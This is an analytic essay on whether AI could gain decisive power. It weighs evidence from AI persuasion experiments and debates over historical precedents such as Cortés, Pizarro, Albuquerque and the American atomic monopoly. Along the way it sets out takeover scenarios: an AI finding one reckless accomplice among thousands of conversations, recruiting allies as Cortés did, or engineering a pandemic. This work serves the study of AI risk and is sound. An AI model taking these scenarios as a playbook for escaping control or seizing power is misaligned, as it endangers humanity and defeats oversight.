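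Someone planning a conflict also needs conditional forecasts. A general wants to know what the enemy will do if he moves his troops north, whereas most tournament questions ask only what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them. Experts there told Alexander that AI has probably improved but is still worse than top superforecasters. Forecasts over many years are even harder to test, because researchers would have to wait for the results.

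### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has moved further ahead of people in persuasion than in forecasting, at least in written conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that AI changes opinions most when it fills a conversation with factual claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI using this strategy with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

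In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 percentage points more than the control conversation.

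| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, the researchers let them practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

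Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and exactly tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

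This result doesn't fully support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the best people are near the limit of what anyone can do with 50 words every minute and a half. But they also thought speed was irrelevant in most areas, and it was decisive in written persuasion.

Their condition about teams and tools is still untested. Each person in these experiments worked alone, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team of debaters with a file of ready-made paragraphs would have closed some of the gap in speed, though nobody knows how much.

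The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings of the proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. To maintain support, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

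It would also have to get them to talk to it, an obstacle that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) stresses. A campaign can buy video advertisements that viewers can't skip, but people have to choose to talk to a chatbot. Participants in the experiments did so because researchers paid them.

### From opinions to costly actions

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

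The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting people to sign the petition. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. So it mostly got people to act on views they already held, rather than against their own interests.

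In the last of the experiments with skilled persuaders, the AI competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a control conversation. The AI clearly outperformed trained people at getting someone to give up money, but the sum was tiny, and charitable giving is the example Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

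Shopping is a little closer to what they had in mind, because a seller's interests can conflict with a buyer's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how often 2,012 people chose a sponsored book. The rate ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. However, a reader may enjoy the sponsored book as much as any other.

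No experiment has measured whether an AI is better than a skilled person at persuading people to empty a savings account, leak an employer's secrets or hand over a password, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. The self-interest half of the prediction therefore remains untested, although people who took it as a general claim that AI can't out-persuade experts were wrong. Fraud cases may eventually provide better evidence, if investigators can compare how much AI and human swindlers take from similar victims.

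Average effects may also be the wrong measure for the takeover argument, since an AI confined to a laboratory might need only one accomplice. Suppose it could persuade one person in a thousand to do something reckless. An experiment of ordinary size would probably detect no effect, but after 3,000 conversations the AI would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such person, though nearly 3,000 others would have had the chance to report it.

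## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions after landing with a few hundred Spaniards. They succeeded only because many local people fought for or obeyed them. An AI with no body and no army would need helpers too, so several writers treat these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, includes Cortés for this reason.

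### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 Spanish soldiers, 16 horses, a few cannon and about 200 Indigenous Cubans. The Aztecs ruled much of the region from Tenochtitlan, an island city where Mexico City now stands. Estimates of the city's population range from about 50,000 to more than 200,000.

The Aztecs took tribute from most of the cities they conquered instead of occupying them. Gardiner argues in *The Aztec Empire* that this was cheap and let them manage with a smaller standing force. This system also left many subject cities with their own rulers and warriors, who could change sides.

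Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him for much of September 1519 before their leaders decided to join him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest of the emperor, Moctezuma, with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand Tlaxcalans. He later took Moctezuma hostage.

The expedition had gone beyond its orders, and in spring 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with around 1,000 men to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a night attack and recruited most of his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards who had stayed in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting that followed, and each side blamed the other. On the night of 30 June, Cortés's army fled along a causeway, and more than half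 of the Spaniards died.

Smallpox had arrived on the coast that spring, probably with Narváez's ships. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn, after the Spaniards had left, and killed the new emperor, who had ruled for less than three months. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 900 Spaniards, 13 small warships his carpenters had built for the lake, and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. The city surrendered on 13 August, after a siege of about eleven weeks.

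### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro had even fewer men. In November 1532, 168 Spaniards, whose lives the historian James Lockhart later traced, went with him to Cajamarca, in the Andes. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through a civil war over the succession between two sons of the emperor Huayna Capac. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed Huayna Capac a few years earlier. Atahualpa, the son who won, was resting near Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands.

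Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards in the town square and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. Pizarro's men were hiding in the buildings around the square. They charged out on horseback and seized Atahualpa. By Spanish accounts, they killed thousands of his followers without losing a man. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and while he was a prisoner his generals mostly held back. Pizarro executed him anyway in July 1533 and entered the capital, Cuzco, that November.

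The Spaniards then ruled through an Inca prince, Manco, until he rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with a huge army. Fewer than 200 Spaniards were inside, and they survived with the help of Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000 during the siege. Manco's forces destroyed several relief columns in the mountains but couldn't retake the city. The Spaniards also fought one another, and a rival faction killed Pizarro in 1541. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

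### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, argued as follows:

1. Within about 30 years, three small forces took control of Mexico, Peru and important ports around the Indian Ocean. Each began with a tiny fraction of its opponents' resources.
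2. All three leaders came from the same corner of Europe, so luck or individual genius is unlikely to explain all three successes.
3. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so.
4. They must therefore have had another advantage, which was probably skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from experience of earlier conquests.
5. An AI with a similarly modest lead in technology and cunning might also take over, and greater intelligence might give it the same benefits that experience gave the Spaniards.

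Kokotajlo supports the fourth step with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He concludes that the equipment alone can't explain the conquest.

Kokotajlo adds that the conquerors at first knew very little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting each other. An AI might therefore be dangerous even if it had to learn about the world as it went along or had other AIs as rivals. He imagines a conflict between ordinary people and people with AI advisers, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side.

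The weakest part of this argument is its description of the odds. Kokotajlo says that Cortés landed with 500 men, about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops, but Cortés did not take the city with those men alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the attackers in the final siege had 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors and the defenders had 80,000 to 300,000. The two sides were fairly evenly matched by then, and roughly 99% of the attacking army was Indigenous.

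Kokotajlo later described conquest as a process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. A force that starts with 500 people and doubles at each step passes 100,000 after eight steps, without having to beat an army hundreds of times its size. This makes his comparison more plausible in one respect, because an AI could also start small and grow. But it also makes the conquest of Mexico very different from an odds game of chess, because Cortés made up for his lack of soldiers by recruiting allies, which Leela cannot do when it starts without a rook.

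The Tlaxcalans were also using Cortés to destroy Tenochtitlan. They supplied far more soldiers than he did and could have finished off his battered army when it retreated to Tlaxcala in July 1520, so from their side the war looks much less like 500 men conquering an empire.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease had played no part in Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests for Portugal in the Indian Ocean. He added that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, a small force would still have conquered a region 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times.

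Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power. Its chain of command collapses, and it can no longer organize its survivors, many of whom are sick or disabled. He accepted that small groups with small advantages sometimes take over large regions, but denied that the small advantages are often enough by themselves. He argued that if disease was the real cause, people should worry more about an AI that engineers a pandemic than about one that is slightly better at diplomacy.

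They also disagreed about the death toll. Barnett cited estimates that 60–90% of the Incas died, while Kokotajlo thought that about half had died by the time of the conquest. He compared this to the Black Death, after which, as far as he knew, no band of adventurers took over a European kingdom. The comparison is of limited use because the plague had also hit the neighboring kingdoms, whereas most of the Spaniards in Mexico had been exposed to smallpox as children and were immune.

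Kokotajlo conceded part of the point and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He then wrote down his predictions and read more history, including William Prescott's nineteenth-century books on the two conquests. Afterward, he thought Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%. He withdrew the caveat after reading what he calls three giant history books.

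The order of events in Mexico partly supports each explanation. Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the capital and captured the emperor before smallpox reached the city, so disease can't explain those successes. But this first attempt, largely free of disease, ended in a rout of his forces. He won on the second attempt, after an epidemic had killed an emperor and a large share of his people. Smallpox killed many Tlaxcalans too, but it didn't necessarily weaken Cortés's position, since some of his allies asked him to help choose successors to rulers who had died.

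Kokotajlo probably shouldn't have withdrawn the caveat. A 10% chance of success is enough to make a small force worth worrying about, but it also means Cortés might well have lost without the epidemic. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war and recruited people from the losing side. Both conquests happened amid chaos and disruption, whatever had caused them.

### What historians say about weapons, gods and allies

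Many people learn that the Aztecs lost because they thought the Spaniards were gods. Writers still use a version of this story as a lesson about technology. In *Silicon Valley strongmen want to lead the West*, Patrikarakos (2025) describes how Giuliano da Empoli's book *The Hour of the Predator* opens with Moctezuma hesitating before strangers who seem to have supernatural powers.

The historian Camilla Townsend rejects the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god in her article *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Cortés did not claim in the letters he wrote during the conquest that anyone thought he was a god. Spanish writers and Indigenous students at schools run by friars developed the story decades later. The students were trying to explain a catastrophe their grandparents had suffered. According to Townsend, Moctezuma was well informed but had no good options. His scouts reported on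 the Spaniards from the beginning, and he had reason to avoid a battle with heavy losses near his capital while his subject cities were watching.

Kokotajlo also rejects the story about gods, but his argument depends on another part of the traditional account, in which Cortés ruled Mexico for months through a captive emperor before the epidemic. Matthew Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), argues that Cortés largely invented this period of control to impress the Spanish king. Townsend thinks Cortés seized Moctezuma only around the time Narváez landed. If they are right, Cortés had much less control of Mexico before the epidemic than Prescott believed, and Kokotajlo's estimate of his chances without the epidemic is too high.

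Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues against the idea that a few exceptional men won through brilliance. By 1519 Spaniards had spent a generation in the Caribbean, and their standard procedure was to seize a local ruler, find allies and use spectacular violence. This supports Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered. But Restall ranks disease and the divisions among Indigenous peoples ahead of Spanish weapons as causes. He thinks steel swords were the most useful of those weapons and guns mattered much less.

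Townsend gives technology a much larger role. Steel, armor and horses let small groups of Spaniards survive battles against far larger forces, and ocean-going ships could keep bringing more men. She traces this advantage to farming, which began thousands of years earlier in Eurasia than in Mexico and gave Eurasians far longer to develop and exchange inventions. She argues that many Indigenous leaders joined Cortés because they correctly judged that his side would eventually win. Her explanation therefore partly overlaps with Restall's, since the technology helped attract the allies he emphasizes.

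Townsend's point about steel is compatible with the work of J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, though the two appear to conflict. His *Myths of military revolution* calls Europe's military innovations insignificant to its expansion before the Industrial Revolution. It credits local support and allies, and especially European deference towards powerful states elsewhere. Sharman means the innovations that changed warfare in Europe around this time, such as massed musketeers and large armies paid by a central state. Cortés and Pizarro had neither, and their steel swords and war horses were much older technologies that his argument doesn't cover.

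They still disagree about how much European equipment mattered overall. Sharman, like Restall, stresses disease and allies in the Americas, and his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) presents Europeans in most of the world as minor players who lived there on other people's terms. Townsend thinks the Spaniards' technological lead over the Aztecs was large enough to make their eventual victory very likely. If she is right, the third step of Kokotajlo's argument fails for Mexico, because the technological lead was not modest.

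### Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The modest-lead argument therefore depends heavily on Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515. Albuquerque usually commanded about 1,000 European soldiers. He fought states that had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armor and cannon were better in some respects, but not dramatically so.

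Albuquerque captured Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, which controlled the sea route to China, in 1511. These were remarkable victories for a force of that size. At Goa he had help from a local privateer, Timoji, who had encouraged him to attack. Bijapur's army drove the Portuguese out within months, and they had to capture the city again.

Albuquerque had not completed his plan to control the region's trade by 1513, although Kokotajlo says he had. He failed to take Aden that year, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to their competitors, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. An assault on the Indian port of Calicut in 1510 had ended in a bloody defeat that almost killed him.

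Barnett objected that Albuquerque mostly conquered trading ports rather than civilizations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had, so its capture still shows that army size is a poor guide to who will win. The reply is fair about Malacca, but it doesn't extend to Asia's great land empires, which Albuquerque never came close to conquering.

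Sharman attributes the difference to what each side wanted. Asian rulers drew most of their wealth from farmland and cared much less about the sea, so they could let Europeans trade along the coast if the Europeans behaved. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. The Portuguese later settled at Macau with the permission of Chinese officials and paid rent.

Sharman probably underrates the ships. A fleet can attack one port with all its strength and leave if that goes badly, while the defenders have to guard every port at once. This helps a small force, and an AI that could strike through computer networks might have a similar advantage. The Portuguese used their ships to take places on the edge of large states, but they never gained the power to govern those states.

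### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo chose Cortés and Pizarro because they were the most extreme examples he knew. He then predicted that a similar story existed from about the same time, searched for one, and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. This is better than choosing all three in hindsight. But he was looking for a successful conqueror, so he couldn't learn from the search how often such attempts failed.

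He also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures alongside their few successes. They had plenty:

| Leader | Target | Men | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, 1517 | Yucatán | about 110 | Maya warriors killed about half; he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León, 1521 | Florida | about 200 | Local warriors drove them off; he died of his wound |
| Francisco de Montejo, 1527–1535 | Yucatán | several hundred | Gave up twice |
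| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | Florida | about 300 marched inland | Four survivors reached Mexico |
| Hernando de Soto, 1539–1543 | Southeast of North America | about 600 | About half survived; founded no colony |

Montejo had sailed to Mexico with Cortés, and de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. Both had steel, horses and as much experience of conquest as almost anyone alive, and de Soto had more than three times as many men as Pizarro. Their failures seriously weaken the idea that a modest lead in technology plus experience is usually enough for conquest.

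The Spaniards failed in places that were poorer and less centralized. Yucatán had many small Maya states, so they had no emperor to capture and no single tribute system to take over. Montejo's family conquered part of the peninsula in the 1540s, but the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for more than three centuries. The Spaniards did best against the two largest empires in the Americas, so the number of people conquered is a poor measure of how hard a conquest was.

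All of this is consistent with Kokotajlo's stated conclusion, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible. But it means that the three successes can't be used to estimate how likely such conquests are. The Spaniards also had many chances, because an expedition could disappear in Florida without endangering Spain, and people in Peru heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico. A failed AI takeover would probably become news around the world within hours, and people elsewhere could prepare for the next attempt.

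### The Aztecs and the unfamiliar weapon

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to make a different point. In Yudkowsky's telling on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, excerpted in *Foyle's Shortform*, Aztecs on the coast see a ship approaching, larger than anything their people could build. One of them isn't worried, because a ship can only carry so many men and Aztec warriors are strong. Another suggests that people who can build such a ship may also have better weapons, perhaps a stick that makes a noise, and whoever it points at falls over. The first asks where that idea came from, since nobody knows how to make such a stick.

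The doubter wrongly treats a weapon as impossible because he can't explain how it would work. Similarly, people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity may be asking for something nobody could describe in advance. *We'd Lose*, the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this subject, also answers the objection that its authors are imagining impossible science-fiction technology. The reviewer in *Book Review* agrees that an AI would probably invent things nobody is considering, but thinks it would win even without them.

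The parable is a good answer to someone who is certain that no unknown weapon exists, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a weapon is or whether it would be decisive. People in Calicut and Aden also saw impressive foreign warships arrive, and they defeated the men who came ashore.

The real guns also mattered less than the ones in the parable. They were slow to reload, and historians rank them well below steel swords and horses in importance. The Aztecs also soon became familiar with them. Cortés fired a cannon for Moctezuma's envoys on the coast in 1519, more than two years before the city fell. During the siege, the Aztecs zigzagged their canoes to avoid gunfire and fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horses. By then they understood the weapons well enough, but they couldn't make steel, breed horses or recover from an epidemic in time. Cajamarca fits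 the parable better, because Atahualpa's followers had never faced a cavalry charge and had no time to learn.

This is worse for people facing an AI than what the parable describes, because recognizing a new technology does not give them the means to resist it. It also suggests looking for ordinary advantages an invader could build on, such as divided opponents and a ruler whose capture would paralyze the state.

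### Experience instead of intelligence

No historian discussed here thinks that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Townsend's explanation, which is based on the history of farming, doesn't depend on any difference in intelligence. We can't use these conquests to judge how much power a gap in intelligence gives, because there was no such gap.

They may still involve a gap in capability. Spaniards who had fought in the Caribbean were probably better at invading unfamiliar countries than the Aztecs were at dealing with invaders from overseas, simply because they had done it before. Kokotajlo's last step replaces this experience with intelligence. But Atahualpa's fatal decision to walk into the square was reasonable given how little he knew about the Spaniards, and a cleverer ruler with the same information might have made the same mistake.

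An AI could gain some of the benefits of experience by reading accounts of Cortés and thousands of other conquerors. Its human opponents could read the same accounts, as well as a large literature on how an AI might try to take over, whereas the Incas had no such warning. But nobody has ever dealt with a hostile superintelligence, so people might misjudge one as badly as Atahualpa misjudged Pizarro.

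Kokotajlo says that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because an even smaller lead was enough. That would follow if nothing else had made up for it. But if steel, horses, immunity and local wars explain most of the Spaniards' success, an AI would need equally useful advantages. It would be immune to disease, which makes Barnett's worry about an engineered pandemic the closest parallel to what happened in Mexico.

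The Tlaxcalans are perhaps the best guide to what might happen to humans who ally with an AI. They were as intelligent as the Spaniards, knew Mexico far better, and were right that allying with Spain would destroy Tenochtitlan. The Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges that lasted for generations, but it also became their ruler.

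## The American atomic monopoly and the 2026 lead in AI hacking

Cortés and Pizarro had advantages that built up over centuries of separate history. An AI project would compete with rivals who read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy the same chips, so its lead would probably last months or a few years. Two examples help us judge how much advantage such a short lead might give. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking.

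### Bostrom's argument about the front-runner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends mainly on the length of the "takeoff", the time a machine needs to go from roughly human-level intelligence to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months, either could happen.

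To judge how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom compiled a table of strategic technologies and the years in which countries acquired them. These are some of the technologies, with the first two countries to reach each one:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
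| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | about 5 years |

The lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955. By that standard the lag was three years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, whereas the first American in space went up and came down in 15 minutes.

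Bostrom argued that even a short lag can matter a lot if progress speeds up. Suppose a project takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", after which the system contributes most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind reaches the crossover in month 15, three months after the leader reaches strong superintelligence. But as Katja Grace points out, before the crossover most of the improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that everyone else is improving about as fast.

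### Why advances usually spread

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated this with Yudkowsky since 2008, expects progress in AI to consist of many small improvements by many groups. They buy, copy and borrow from one another, so a group that kept to itself would have to match everyone else's work alone. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", and that getting many details right mattered more.

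Hanson's research career in AI ended in the 1990s, long before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer made a very large difference, which counts against Hanson's view of architecture. But Google researchers published the design in 2017, and the companies that gained most from it included Google's competitors, which supports his view that advances spread.

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano adds that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. He calculates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world economy. A company that spent $50 billion a year would need to become only 200 times as productive to reach the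 same output.

A commenter objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs.

### Kokotajlo's case for a lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

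He starts from military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He estimates that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and notes that one new warship could often have sunk a whole fleet of the previous generation. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

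Kokotajlo then uses a simple model to explain how a project could stay ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Each project publishes some of its discoveries, which everyone can use, and hoards the rest. The project with the most hoarded discoveries is therefore ahead of every rival, and the gap grows.

How fast a lead grows depends on who publishes their discoveries. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and nine rivals make ten each. If everyone publishes half, the leader can use 57 discoveries a year and each rival 56, so after ten years the leader is only about two months ahead. If the leader publishes nothing and the rivals publish half, the lead after ten years is 17 months. If no one publishes, it is two years. Kokotajlo adds that discoveries can speed up research, which would widen the gap.

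The rivals could respond by sharing only with each other. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organize, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argues that a successful coalition would itself be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

Secrecy has a mixed record. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than an economy can. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

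His scenario requires faster progress than he set out to assume. He compares a six-month lead to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At the 10 to 100 times he assumed, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his 30-year threshold.

A larger problem with his comparison is that the Germany of 1939 arrives in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built. A project 30 years ahead in knowledge would still have to manufacture its weapons, in factories that might not run any faster than before.

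### What a lead in time is worth

A simple formula converts a lead in time into a lead in capability. Suppose a capability doubles every *T* months, and the follower is *L* months behind the leader on the same path. The leader's level divided by the follower's is then

ratio = 2^(L/T)

A lead of a given length is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A one-year lead is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months.

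This holds only if the follower stays the same number of months behind when progress speeds up. If copying speeds up as much as discovery does, a follower who used to need 12 months to catch up now needs three, and the ratio falls from 16 back to 2. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up only a little, since they depend on people and institutions that stay the same. But AI could also help a follower work out for itself what the leader has done.

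The ratio also has to measure something useful. A system that can finish tasks 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as powerful, and it might have no extra power if some other obstacle stops both sides. But a factor of 1.1 could be decisive if it were just enough to break a defense. The formula also assumes that progress continues at the same rate, which was not true of atomic weapons.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

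The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recommends the atomic bomb as a case study because governments knew from the start how important it would be, and all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one. The United States succeeded first, used two bombs on Japan in August 1945, and then sent most of its armed forces home. Declassified official figures give the size of its stockpile:

| Year | US atomic bombs |
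|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Few of the early American atomic bombs were ready to use. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, they were stored in pieces, and 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. As late as 1948, only about 30 American bombers could carry them. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later recalled that when he took over in early 1947, probably only one bomb would have worked.

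The Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe. By 1948 it had cut its forces from more than 11 million people to about 2.9 million, but the United States had only about 1.5 million. Western planners credited the Soviets with 175 divisions. Many were well below full strength, but the planners still expected the Soviets to overrun most of Western Europe if war came.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if 133 atomic bombs hit 70 Soviet cities, they would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee concluded that this wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army from advancing into Western Europe. A commenter under Grace's post makes a similar argument, pointing out that the Soviet Union lost much of its territory and industry to the German invasion in 1941–42 and recovered. The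 whole war killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times the committee's estimate for the atomic attack.

American attempts to get concessions with the bomb had little success. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the United States sent 60 bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin continued the blockade for another ten months, until the airlift of supplies had clearly defeated it.

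The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he didn't want to look frightened. The bomb may have helped deter a Soviet attack, but it didn't stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or winning the Chinese civil war in 1949.

The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for international control. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and didn't trust a body in which Western countries and their friends had the majority. The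 plan failed, and Soviet scientists continued the crash program that Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

### How long Americans thought they had

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore. But they found enough of it in Eastern Europe and at home. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had estimated three or four years.

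In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most likely in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

Groves therefore overestimated the lead by at least 11 years and the CIA by about four. Spies helped the Soviets copy the American design, but Bush and Conant had made their accurate estimate without knowing how much those spies would pass on. Such overestimates can affect policy, because a government that expects to stay ahead for 20 years has little reason to hurry to make a deal or to attack.

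### Why the monopoly did not become domination

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use or threaten force while it had the advantage. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a realistic country would destroy the atomic facilities of any power that wasn't a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one.

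Material limits are enough to explain the first three years of the monopoly. With a dozen unassembled bombs, the United States could have destroyed some cities but couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union or protected its allies. It also had poor maps of many targets and knew little about where the Soviet bomb program was.

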